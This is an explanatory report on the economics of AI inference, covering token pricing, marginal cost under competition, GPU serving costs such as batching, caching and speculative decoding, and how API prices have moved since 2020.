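# The Long-Run Price of AI Inference: Cost, Competition and Demand

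## The difference between cost, price and value

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer, a translation or working code. Training is the earlier computation that sets the model's parameters. A company trains a model once and then runs it for customers an enormous number of times, and selling those runs has become an industry. Prices for a given level of performance have fallen steeply, and observers disagree about where the fall will stop. The cost of inference is what it takes to produce, its price is what it sells for, and its value is what it is worth to the people who use it. These three quantities need not move in the same direction, but they are confused in the common prediction that the value of inference will fall to its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit.

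*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) divides the sellers into layers. Creators such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the models. Inference providers own or rent the computers that run them, and aggregators such as OpenRouter let customers send requests to many providers through a single account. Some firms work in more than one layer. Only the creator and its licensed partners can sell a closed model. The creator of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so any firm with suitable hardware can host it and charge for the output.

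### How sellers bill for inference

Sellers charge for text by the token, the small unit in which a model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* documentation gives a rough estimate of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token of English, so a 600-word page is about 800 tokens. Businesses mostly buy through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The API price is the posted charge for that access, usually in dollars per million tokens. Large customers can negotiate discounts.

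The bill has three main parts. Input tokens are the text that the customer sends. Output tokens are the text that the model generates, and they cost more. Cached input is text that the model has already processed and stored, such as a long set of instructions that opens every request; sellers discount it heavily because they can skip the work of processing it again. OpenAI multiplies the number of tokens of each kind by the rate for that kind and adds up the results:

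charge = (input tokens × input rate) + (cached input tokens × cached rate) + (output tokens × output rate)

In late 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the model at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. A coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs 40 cents for input and 60 cents for output, or one dollar in total. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total drops to about 69 cents, not counting the one-time charge for storing the text there.

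The price of a token differs from the price of a task. OpenAI charges the same rate per token at every level of reasoning effort, but a higher level can use more tokens and so raise the bill. The rate does depend on how long the customer is willing to wait. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists batch processing at half the standard rate and a fast mode at double.

### Short-run and long-run cost

Fixed costs are costs that do not grow with the amount sold. For an AI developer, these include research and training. A model costs the same to train whether customers buy a million tokens from it or a quadrillion. Marginal cost is the extra cost of supplying one more unit. Short-run marginal cost is the extra cost of supplying that unit from machines already in place, such as the electricity a request uses. Long-run marginal cost also includes the machines, buildings and power supply needed to provide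 the unit.

"Short run" and "long run" refer to what the seller can change, not to a number of months or years. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Short-run and long-run equilibria* explains this with a bakery. The owner sells 120 loaves a day at €2 each. Each loaf costs €1.50 to make with the existing ovens, or €1.75 on average once the cost of financing premises and equipment is included. That leaves a profit of 25 cents a loaf, so the owner buys more ovens and bakes 200 loaves a day at an average cost of €1.71. Other bakers do the same, and the extra bread pushes the price down to €1.74, where it roughly settles. It doesn't fall to €1.50, because at that price nobody would recover the money spent on ovens.

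For inference, the equipment is chips and data centres. A textbook summary from Macmillan notes that short-run and long-run marginal cost are equal when a seller has just the right amount of equipment for its sales. When half the machines are idle, one more request costs very little. When every machine is busy, serving one more customer means delaying or refusing another, and the short-run marginal cost can rise well above the long-run figure. Anyone who claims that inference sells "at cost" therefore needs to specify which cost they mean.

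### What inference is worth to buyers

Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give for a unit rather than go without it. It depends on the alternatives as well as on the need. CORE Econ's *Buying and selling* gives the example of a market for second-hand textbooks, where no student will pay more than the campus bookshop charges for a new copy, however badly the student needs the book. Similarly, a firm that can get the same work from two AI companies will not pay one of them more than the other charges, though it might pay far more than either price if it would otherwise have to leave the work undone. Consumer surplus, a concept CORE Econ credits to the nineteenth-century economist Alfred Marshall, is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay.

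With these terms in hand, "the value of inference falls to marginal cost" can mean any of three things:

- The price falls to marginal cost.
- The worth of the last unit bought falls to marginal cost, because buyers keep finding further uses until the next one is worth barely more than the price.
- The total worth of inference to its users falls.

Competition can lower the price of a good and the value of the last unit while the good's total value rises. Adam Smith described the old puzzle behind this in 1776: water costs almost nothing although people cannot live without it, while diamonds, which nobody needs, are expensive. Economists in the 1870s resolved it by separating the value of one more unit from the value of the whole supply. When water is plentiful, another bucket adds little value, and the price reflects the value of that last bucket.

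In a hypothetical market, ten buyers each want an AI model to do one task. The first values it at $10, the second at $9, and so on down to $1 for the tenth. Each task costs the seller $1 to run. At a price of $6, five of them buy. They receive $40 of value and spend $30, which leaves them a surplus of $10. At a price of $1, all ten buy. They receive $55 of value and spend $10, which leaves them a surplus of $45.

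| Price | Tasks bought | Total value | Spending | Consumer surplus | Sellers' income above marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5 | $40 | $30 | $10 | $25 |
| $4 | 7 | $49 | $28 | $21 | $21 |
| $1 | 10 | $55 | $10 | $45 | $0 |

When the price falls from $6 to $1, the value of the last task bought also falls from $6 to $1, but the total value rises by $15. Measuring AI's value by sellers' revenue would instead show a two-thirds fall. Most of the buyers' gain is a transfer from sellers. Buyers gain $35, of which $25 previously went to sellers. Only the other $10 is new, because the five extra tasks are worth $15 and cost $5 to run. The ten buyers could equally be ten uses inside a single company, ranked from most to least valuable.

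The example holds the ten valuations fixed, but in real markets they change. A better model can reduce what people would pay for an older model's output. Some valuations also depend on how many other people buy. A polished sales letter that stood out when few firms could afford one is worth less to each firm once every competitor sends the same. Where that effect is strong, total worth could fall along with the price, and the table would no longer be a guide.

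Whether spending rises or falls as prices drop depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. In the ten-buyer market, elasticity is above one at high prices, where a cut from $10 to $9 doubles sales and raises spending from $10 to $18. It is about one in the middle of the range, where a cut from $6 to $5 leaves spending at $30. It is below one at low prices, where a cut from $2 to $1 adds only one buyer to the existing nine and reduces spending from $18 to $10.

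Demirer and colleagues describe the general case of a competitive market in which price equals a constant marginal cost *c*. Buyers demand a quantity *D(c)* and spend *c × D(c)*, so a fall in *c* raises total spending only when the elasticity of demand exceeds one. The paper also distinguishes the elasticity of the whole market from that of a single provider. A provider that cuts its price attracts new use and takes customers from its rivals, so its sales respond more strongly than total demand does.

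### When price equals marginal cost

Under perfect competition, price equals marginal cost. A seller too small to affect the market price gains from every extra unit that costs less than that price to produce, so it expands until the cost of the next unit equals the price. If sellers then earn more than a normal return on their capital, new sellers enter, supply grows and the price falls. A Macmillan economics textbook gives two necessary conditions, a standardised product and many producers without large market shares, and adds free entry as a third that often holds. For inference, four conditions matter most: identical products, free entry, no fixed cost to recover, and capacity that can expand.

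Even identical goods, which sellers can compete on only by price, sell at different prices when buyers do not search hard. CORE Econ's *Supply, demand, and competitive equilibrium* gives the example of the board game Monopoly, which British online retailers were selling for between £20.59 and £37.20 in May 2022. Prices for hosted AI models vary too. Demirer and colleagues compared providers running the same open-weight model and found that the standard deviation of their prices in some cases reached 1.7 times the average. Faster providers tended to charge more, but the spread was larger than the researchers had expected from differences in service.

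Free entry is more plausible for hosting than for development, because a host needs chips and a downloaded model, while a new developer has to pay for training before it has anything to sell. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) reports significant entry costs in model development, together with falling prices and a growing number of developers and providers. This suggests that entry can put pressure on prices even when it is expensive. The brief adds that users will keep the benefit in the long run only if they can switch suppliers easily and no gatekeeper shuts out rivals.

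Many competitive firms have fixed costs and still sell at marginal cost. CORE Econ gives the example of a cake maker whose daily cost is 50 + 0.18*q*², where *q* is the number of cakes. The marginal cost, 0.36*q*, rises with output. In the long run, sixty such firms sell at a price of 6, which equals both the marginal cost of the last cake and the average cost of all the cakes, including the fixed 50. The earlier cakes cost less than 6 to make, and the margin on them covers the fixed cost. If marginal cost is flat, so that the next million tokens cost about as much as the last million, a price equal to marginal cost leaves no such margin. If the seller in the ten-buyer market has a training bill of $20, it loses the whole $20 at a price of $1, and the lowest whole-dollar price that recovers the bill is $4. CORE Econ notes that where average cost keeps falling even at large scale, a few big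 firms tend to win the market and gain the power to set prices.

A seller that has already paid for training may still have to accept less than full cost. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a firm has a fixed cost of $10 and a variable cost of 5*q*², where *q* is its output, and the price falls from $30 to $10. The firm's best output is then one unit, which brings in $10 against a total cost of $15. It keeps producing because it loses only $5, whereas it would lose $10 by producing nothing. Competition can push down the price of an existing model in the same way without giving anyone a reason to train the next one. According to CORE Econ, firms facing less competition are more likely to undertake research, since rivals cannot as easily take the reward by copying their work.

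Limited capacity can also push price above cost, even when many sellers compete fiercely. Suppose the sellers in the ten-buyer market together own only enough machines for five tasks. At $1, all ten customers want to buy, so the price rises until five of them drop out, somewhere above $5 and no higher than $6. The difference between that price and the $1 cost is a scarcity rent, income that exists because capacity cannot expand fast enough.

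So a price of $6 on a marginal cost of $1 could come from a shortage of machines among competing sellers. A monopolist would also choose $6, because it earns $25 above marginal cost at that price and only $24 at $5 or $7. A seller with a training bill of $25 would break even only at $6. The price is the same in all three cases, but how long it lasts depends on the cause. New machines would end the shortage and a rival would undercut the monopolist, but each new model brings another training bill. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) describes a dispute between people who fear that AI will become an oligopoly, a market that a few firms dominate, and people who expect open models to make inference a commodity. Much of that disagreement is about which of the four conditions hold, and the long-run price depends on them too.

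## What it costs to produce a token

The cost of producing a token is the hourly price of the computer divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. The number of tokens varies far more than the price. The same chip running the same model can produce thirty times as many tokens in one setup as in another, because of how the model processes prompts and generates answers.

### One request, step by step

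Suppose a customer sends a 10,000-token contract and asks for a 500-token summary. The model that will write it is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, stored in the memory of specialised chips called GPUs. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an operator has to split the model across several chips. Processing a single token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total. Before the chips can do that arithmetic, they have to move the parameters from memory to the circuits that perform it.

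The system first reads the prompt, a stage called prefill. All 10,000 tokens are available from the start, so the chips can process them in parallel, using each parameter they read from memory for thousands of tokens at once. The system also stores some intermediate results for each token in the key-value (KV) cache, which the model will use later.

The model writes the answer in a stage called decode, one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. After producing a token, the model adds it to the text and runs again, so a 500-token summary takes about 500 runs. Each run moves the weights and the KV cache through the chips to produce a single token. Moving this data takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time.

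Operators reduce this waste by serving many users together. The chips fetch the weights once and use them to produce the next token for everyone in the batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the calculation for the simplest case, a short prompt on a single chip:

time per step = the larger of (size of weights ÷ memory speed) and (2 × parameters × users in batch ÷ arithmetic speed)

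chip time per token = time per step ÷ users in batch

The smaller Llama 3 8B has 16 gigabytes of weights. An H100 can read 3.3 terabytes a second and perform a quadrillion operations a second. For each token, it needs about 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights and only 0.016 milliseconds to do one user's arithmetic. With a single user, it produces about 206 tokens a second, so if the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost $2.69. A second user adds almost nothing to the time. Everyone still gets about 206 tokens a second until there are about 300 users, when a million tokens cost less than one cent. Past that point, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and more users slow everyone down without making tokens cheaper.

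In real services, the cost stays above a cent. Erdil assumes chips sustain about 70% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 75% of their advertised memory speed. Larger models need several chips, which lose time exchanging results. Users share the weights, but each has a separate KV cache that the chips must read at every step, so batching doesn't spread that part of the cost.

### Why output, cached input and speed have different prices

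Output tokens cost more than input tokens because decode leaves more of the chip idle than prefill does. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil estimates that decode uses about 17% of the chip's arithmetic capacity, while prefill should use 50% or more. That implies input should cost about a third as much as output, the same ratio OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in 2024. Across practical speeds, Erdil estimates that prefill uses three to five times as much of the chip's capacity as decode. Claude Fable 5.2's output price is five times its input price, which is at the top of that range.

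With cached input, the operator skips the prefill and fetches the stored KV cache from memory or disk. The saving matters most for agents, which work through a task in many steps and send the model the whole history again at each one. *InferenceX Articles* (2026), from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, describes a test built from real coding sessions in which the median input is 140,000 tokens and up to 99.2% of a typical input could come from the cache. At Fable 5.2's rates, an input of that size costs $1.12 if it is all new and less than four cents if 99.2% of it is cached, excluding the storage charge. The cached text has to match the earlier input exactly from the beginning, because each stored result depends on everything before it. OpenAI's coding agent therefore only adds to the end of its history.

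A long text raises the cost of the answer even when the text is cached, because the chips read its KV cache again for every output token. Erdil calculates this cost for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. Each token of context takes up about 360 kilobytes, so with 100,000 tokens of context the chips must read 36 gigabytes to produce one token. On H100s at $2 an hour, that reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3 avoids most of this cost by compressing its context to about 60 kilobytes per token. Most sellers charge the same output rate regardless of context length, so customers with short prompts may be paying part of the cost of serving customers with long ones.

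Serving each user faster costs more because it requires smaller batches. In one setup that SemiAnalysis measured, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second, so each token took about thirty times as much chip time. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, a million tokens from the open-weight Kimi model cost $0.058 on Nvidia's GB200 system with about 1,200 requests running together, and $0.705 with about 27 running at a much higher speed.

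Adding chips is the other way to go faster, since each chip then reads a smaller share of the weights. But the chips must combine their results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes a few millionths of a second however little data it carries. Beyond a certain number of chips, the exchanges add more time than the reduced reading saves, so buying more of the same chips no longer increases speed.

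### How the theory compares with real services

Erdil checked these calculations against the speeds and prices of commercial hosts in 2024, recorded by the tracking firm Artificial Analysis. The best host using Nvidia chips sold Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second for 20 cents per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second for 90 cents. In a simple version of the model, with H100s at $2 an hour, both services were within a factor of two of the fastest possible speed. Their prices were less than twice the rental cost of the chips. The theory also implies that top speed is inversely proportional to the square root of a model's size. Scaling from 400 tokens a second for the 8-billion-parameter model gives 135 for 70 billion parameters and 56 for 405 billion. The leading hosts were close to both speeds.

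The full version, which adds network capacity and longer texts, fitted less well at first. The leading host of Llama 3 70B was faster for its price than should have been possible under this version, even assuming the host had compressed the weights to one byte each. Erdil could account for the result only by adding speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one run. This roughly halves the time per token. It's a reasonable guess about what the host was doing, but Erdil made it after seeing the result, so the full version's fit is weaker evidence than the early match. To explain why hosts chose to run as fast as they did, Erdil also had to assume that customers value a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed.

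All of this concerns open-weight models, whose sizes are public. Outsiders would have to guess a closed model's design to run the same check on it.

### From an hour of machine time to a million tokens

The cost of a million tokens follows from three numbers:

cost per million tokens = hourly machine cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × share of time in use)

A chip that costs $3 an hour and runs at 2,000 tokens a second produces 7.2 million tokens in a fully busy hour, at about $0.42 per million. If it is busy only 40% of the time, it produces 2.88 million tokens for the same $3, and the cost rises to $1.04 per million.

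Both inputs are realistic. vLLM, an open-source project whose software many hosts use, reported about 2,200 tokens a second per chip for a DeepSeek model on Nvidia's H200. The cloud company Spheron (2026) was renting out H100s at $2.98 an hour in mid-November 2026. But the hourly cost depends heavily on who is paying. SemiAnalysis put the cost of owning an H100 at $1.17 an hour for a very large cloud company in July 2026, while Spheron gives about $6.16 as the on-demand price at CoreWeave, a larger rival. For a chip running constantly at 2,000 tokens a second, those rates work out to $0.16 and $0.86 per million tokens. A host that rents its chips also pays for the owner's profit and idle hours, and in a shortage, rent can rise far above the cost of ownership.

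The formula also doesn't specify which tokens to count. Some benchmarks divide the cost of the machine by input and output tokens together, while others divide it by output tokens alone. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, a common test setting, the second method gives a figure nine times as high for the same work on the same machine.

### What makes up the hourly cost

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that an A800, an older Nvidia chip, costs about $0.79 an hour in depreciation, electricity and maintenance, with a typical range of $0.51 to $0.99. This excludes the cost of financing (interest on borrowed money or the return investors expect on their own), which is too large to ignore for newer, more expensive chips.

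A rough split of the GB200's cost starts from SemiAnalysis's July 2026 estimate that owning one costs a large cloud company $1.86 per chip-hour. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, a guide from the venture capital firm Wing, puts a rack of 72 of these chips at about $3 million, or roughly $41,700 each. It also reports that large cloud companies write off AI servers over four to six years, and that industrial electricity in the United States cost an average of 9.17 cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2026. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) counts 2.17 kilowatts for each B200, a chip of the same generation, including its share of cooling and other overheads. The 10% cost of capital in the table is an assumption.

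| Part of the cost | Basis | Dollars per chip-hour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $41,700 over five years | 0.95 | 51% |
| Financing | 10% a year on half the purchase price, the average amount outstanding | 0.24 | 13% |
| Electricity | 2.17 kW at 9.17 cents per kWh | 0.20 | 11% |
| Building and operations | the remainder | 0.47 | 25% |
| Total | SemiAnalysis estimate | 1.86 | 100% |

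The remainder is plausible. Wing gives $196 per kilowatt per month as a typical wholesale rent for data-centre space in North America, or about 54 cents an hour for a chip that needs two kilowatts. A company that owns its buildings should pay somewhat less. The chip's lifespan is the least certain number. Depreciation is $1.19 an hour over four years and $0.79 over six, and that 40-cent difference is twice the cost of electricity.

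### Marginal cost on an idle machine and on a full one

Most of that hourly cost doesn't change when another request arrives. Shan and colleagues measured about 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt for DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200 chips, with each user getting 50 tokens a second. That is about 1,085 tokens a second per chip. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning a B200 at $1.73 an hour, so a million tokens cost about 44 cents when the chip is always busy, and about 5 cents of that is electricity. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token for different models, or between 1 and 18 cents per million tokens at the same electricity price.

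On an idle machine, the short-run marginal cost of a million tokens is about 5 cents, a ninth of the full cost. Even that is a little high, because an idle chip draws some power anyway. If the machine is already running a half-empty batch, adding a user costs even less, because the chips are already fetching the weights for the other users and have spare arithmetic capacity.

The marginal cost is higher when the machine is full. Suppose the operator sells these tokens at 80 cents per million and has more customers than it can serve. Producing a million tokens for a new customer then means producing a million fewer for an existing one. The electricity bill is the same either way, but the operator gives up 80 cents of income, so the marginal cost is 80 cents. That is sixteen times the figure for the same chip with idle capacity, and nearly double the full cost of 44 cents.

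When demand falls at night, DeepSeek moves some of its machines from serving to research and training. For a company that does this, the cost of selling another token then includes the value of the research it displaces as well as the electricity. A host with nothing else to run can gain from selling at almost any price above the cost of power while demand is low.

### DeepSeek's figures for one day in 2025

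Developers rarely publish what serving costs them. DeepSeek's *Day 6* is an exception, covering its V3 and R1 models over the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025, Beijing time. The company used an average of 226.75 servers, with a peak of 278, each containing eight Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the day's cost was $87,072. The models processed 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion came from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens.

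DeepSeek then calculated that billing every token at R1's prices would have brought in revenue of $562,027. Those prices were $0.14 per million tokens for cached input, $0.55 for other input and $2.19 for output. It reported a "cost profit margin" of 545%, which is profit divided by cost. The same figures give a gross margin, the share of revenue left after serving costs, of about 85%.

DeepSeek collected less than this theoretical sum because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. It did not publish its actual revenue, but by its figures, 15.5% of the theoretical sum would have covered the machines. That share would not have covered training, research or staff, and it is based on an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which may not match what DeepSeek paid.

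The figures are at least consistent with each other. DeepSeek reported that a server handled about 73,700 input tokens a second during prefill or 14,800 output tokens a second during decode. At those rates, the day's input would have occupied about 95 servers around the clock and the output about 131. The total, about 226, matches the reported average. At $16 per server-hour, input cost about 6 cents per million tokens and output about 30 cents.

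That fivefold gap exaggerates the difference between reading and writing, since more than half of the input came from the cache and needed little work. Assigning the whole cost of prefill to the 266 billion new tokens gives about 14 cents per million, nearly half the cost of output. Decode was also unusually cheap because DeepSeek ran it slowly, at 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user, which allowed very large batches. Erdil calculates a cost of $1.10 per million tokens for the same model at 116 tokens a second, also with chips at $2 an hour.

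DeepSeek also lowered its cost per token by moving servers to other work at night. If it had kept all 278 servers for customers around the clock, the day would have cost $106,752, or 23% more, for the same number of tokens.

### OpenAI's savings in 2026

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), published on 29 July, describes how better software cut the cost of running its models. The company had GPT-5.6 Sol look for waste in the code that runs the model. Sol found calculations that the system could do in advance, do in parallel or skip, and it rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out the arithmetic on the GPU. Together with other kernel work, these changes cut the total cost of serving by 20%.

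The second saving came from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. Checking five tokens takes the large model about as long as writing one, because it can process all five at once, as it does with a prompt. It keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects, and a correction rule gives the final text the same probabilities as if the large model had written all of it. If the large model accepts each token with probability *a* and the small model drafts *n* at a time, Erdil's formula gives an average of (1 − *a*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *a*) tokens per check. With 80% acceptance and five drafted tokens, that is about 3.4. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own drafting model, and OpenAI reports that the improved version made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

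Together, the two stated gains reduce costs by somewhere between 20% and 30%. A 15% rise in output from the same machines lowers the cost of generation by about 13% but doesn't change the cost of reading prompts. If generation were the whole cost and the savings were independent, the total reduction would be about 30%. OpenAI also says that spreading requests more evenly over its machines "dramatically reduced" costs, but gives no number. Willison (2026) notes in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* that the company cut the price of its small model Luna by 80% the day after the post. The two measured savings are far too small to explain that cut.

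### Savings from hardware, software and smaller models

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* isolates the effect of hardware by comparing the same model on the H100 and the newer GB200, which costs about 60% more per hour. At 54 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.59 on the H100 and $0.082 on the GB200. At 100 tokens a second, they cost $2.18 and $0.11, a twentyfold difference. Much of the gain comes from the fast network that links all 72 chips in a GB200 rack, which lets an operator spread a model over more chips and serve more users each time the chips read the model's weights.

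Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, brings a smaller improvement at ordinary speeds. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, estimate its ownership cost at $3.57 per chip-hour, nearly twice that of the GB200. Using CoreWeave's early tests, they find that its tokens are about 1.5 times cheaper than the GB200's at up to 100 tokens a second per user, and three times cheaper at 200 to 250. CoreWeave and Nvidia advertised ten times as many tokens per megawatt, but they compared it with a GB200 running software from 2025, so part of that gain came from software improvements that GB200 owners already had.

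Better software can greatly lower the cost per token on existing machines. Shan and colleagues tracked DeepSeek V4 Pro from its release in late April 2026 to early June. On the same B200 chips with the same power supply, output rose from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt. On AMD's MI355X chip, it rose more than a hundredfold in a month. The AMD gain largely reflects a very low starting point of one or two tokens a second per user, so it is a weak guide to how much software can improve a service that already works.

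For a given chip and model, savings from software have a hard limit. Llama 3 70B at two bytes per parameter needs about 11 cents' worth of arithmetic per million tokens on an H100 at $2 an hour. When decode uses 17% of the chip's capacity, perfect software could cut the cost at most about sixfold. Memory bandwidth limits speed in a similar way. An eight-chip B200 server can read 64 terabytes a second, and the open-weight model GLM-5 has to read 42 gigabytes of one-byte parameters for each token, so a single user can't get more than about 1,500 tokens a second without drafting. In SemiAnalysis's tests, the best conventional software using one-byte parameters reached 136 tokens a second, and a specialised program called TileRT reached 494.

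Smaller models avoid these limits by reducing the work. Developers can store each parameter in fewer bits. Erdil estimates that cutting Llama 3 70B from sixteen bits per parameter to eight lowers the cost per million tokens from $0.70 to $0.37, and that four bits lowers it to $0.23. Heavy compression can make the answers worse, however. Developers can also use only part of the model for each token. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 divide most of their layers into 256 sections, called experts, and send each token through eight of them. A third method is to train a smaller model to do what a larger one did. How far this can go is unknown, because there is no formula for the smallest model that can do a given job.

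Better hardware raises the limits on software, but some parts of a chip improve faster than others. According to SemiAnalysis, memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read per second, grows two to three times with each generation of GPU, while memory latency, the delay before the data starts to arrive, has not improved at all. Speed also rises less than bandwidth does. Groq's chips have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, but Erdil found them only two to three times as fast for a single user, because the delays in communication between chips remain. These delays restrict fast service much more than cheap service, since an operator with large batches can do other work while waiting.

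Thermodynamics sets a lower limit on the energy needed to produce a token, because erasing a bit of information always takes a minimum amount. *Photons = Tokens* estimates that current hardware uses 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times the minimum. A gap that large implies counting only the dozen or two bits that specify a token, and not the billions of operations needed to choose it. A stricter count for Llama 3 70B might assume that each of its 140 billion operations erases sixteen bits, which gives a minimum of about six billionths of a joule per token. Current energy use, at roughly 0.4 to 7 joules, is still at least tens of millions of times higher. Free electricity would cut the GB200's hourly cost by only about a tenth. Half of that cost is the purchase price of the hardware, which includes the profits of Nvidia and its suppliers and so depends on competition among chipmakers as well as on physics.

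## How API prices have moved since 2020

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists the model at $60 per million tokens in November 2021. In late 2026, OpenAI's most capable model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. For a typical mix of the two, that is about a quarter of GPT-3's 2021 price. The price of GPT-3-level performance fell much further, to 7 cents per million tokens by October 2024, less than an eight-hundredth of the 2021 price.

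Both figures are right, because they answer different questions. There are four common ways to measure the price of inference:

- The posted price is the rate on the seller's list for a named model.
- The quality-adjusted price is the lowest rate at which any model reaches a fixed level of performance.
- The average price paid is total spending on tokens divided by the number of tokens.
- The cost per completed task is what a buyer spends to get one piece of work done, however many tokens it takes.

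### Posted prices

Posted prices are the easiest to collect. Analysts often blend the input and output rates into one number. Epoch AI's figures match a blend of three input tokens to one output token, which turns GPT-4's launch rates of $30 and $60 into $37.50. The table below uses this blend for selected leading OpenAI models. Prices up to 2024 come from Epoch AI, and the 2026 prices use rates from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, and Willison's (2026) pricing notes.

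| Date | Model | Blended price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | GPT-3 | $60.00 |
| September 2022 | GPT-3 | $20.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $7.50 |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, revised version | $4.38 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $11.25 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $20.00 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $16.00 |

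OpenAI's best model costs more than three times as much per token in November 2026 as in August 2024. It is also a far better model, which posted prices alone don't show. It is not always clear, either, which new model replaces which old one. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced Astra above its existing Sol line, at $10 for input and $50 for output, and halved Sol's price the same month. The input price therefore rose from $4 to $10 for customers who always buy the best model, and fell from $4 to $2 for those who stayed with Sol.

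Sellers can also change what a customer pays without changing list prices, by changing how the model divides text into tokens. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, has the same standard rates as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but splits the same text into more tokens. In Willison's tests, the English text of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights went from 2,356 tokens to 3,341, an increase of 42%. The token count rose by about 28% for a long Python file and hardly rose for a Chinese translation of the Declaration. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at a one-third discount, $2 instead of $3 per million input tokens. For the English document, the extra tokens reduce the saving on input to about 5%.

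Some providers also charge more per token for long prompts. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna also starts at $0.10, but its rate rises only to $0.20, and only above 272,000 tokens. The median input in SemiAnalysis's test of coding agents was 140,000 tokens, and input of that length would cost five times as much on Haiku as on Luna.

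Other customers pay much less than list price. Meta charges $0.10 and $0.20 for a version of its Muse Spark 1.2 model if customers let it use their data to improve its products, compared with $1.25 and $4.25 for the ordinary version. Subscriptions can also be much cheaper than paying API rates. In June 2026 Willison had a $100 plan with each of OpenAI and Anthropic, and was using tokens on each plan that would have cost about $1,000 a month at API rates.

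### The price of a fixed level of performance

A quality-adjusted price starts from a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. At each date, the analyst looks for the cheapest model that scores at least that well:

quality-adjusted price at date *t* = lowest price at date *t* among models that score *q* or higher

Epoch AI tracked the price of matching well-known models' scores on six benchmarks. GPT-4, for example, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Each time a cheaper model reached that score, it became the next point in the series, and Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend through the points. The price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year. Across all the benchmarks and target scores, the decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

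The slow end of the range comes from older, weaker models. Matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost $2.00 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.07 in October 2024. The fast end comes from matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and is based on only four prices, which fell 60-fold over seven months, from $7.50 to $6.00, $2.19 and then $0.12. The 900-fold annual figure extrapolates that fall to a full year, and Epoch AI cautions that the fastest drops are recent and may not last.

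The last of those four prices belongs to Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft. Phi 4 is the final point in nine of Epoch AI's 21 series, so those series may overstate the fall in prices if it is less useful than its scores suggest. Without it, the next very cheap model to match GPT-4o on the science questions is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 18 cents in February 2025. The decline between the first and last prices then slows from a factor of over 1,000 per year to about 160, which is still extremely fast.

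Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of about 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They combined Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark with archived prices from Artificial Analysis, and worked out what it cost to run the whole test. Then they estimated this equation:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = *a* + *b* × logit(score) + *c* × time

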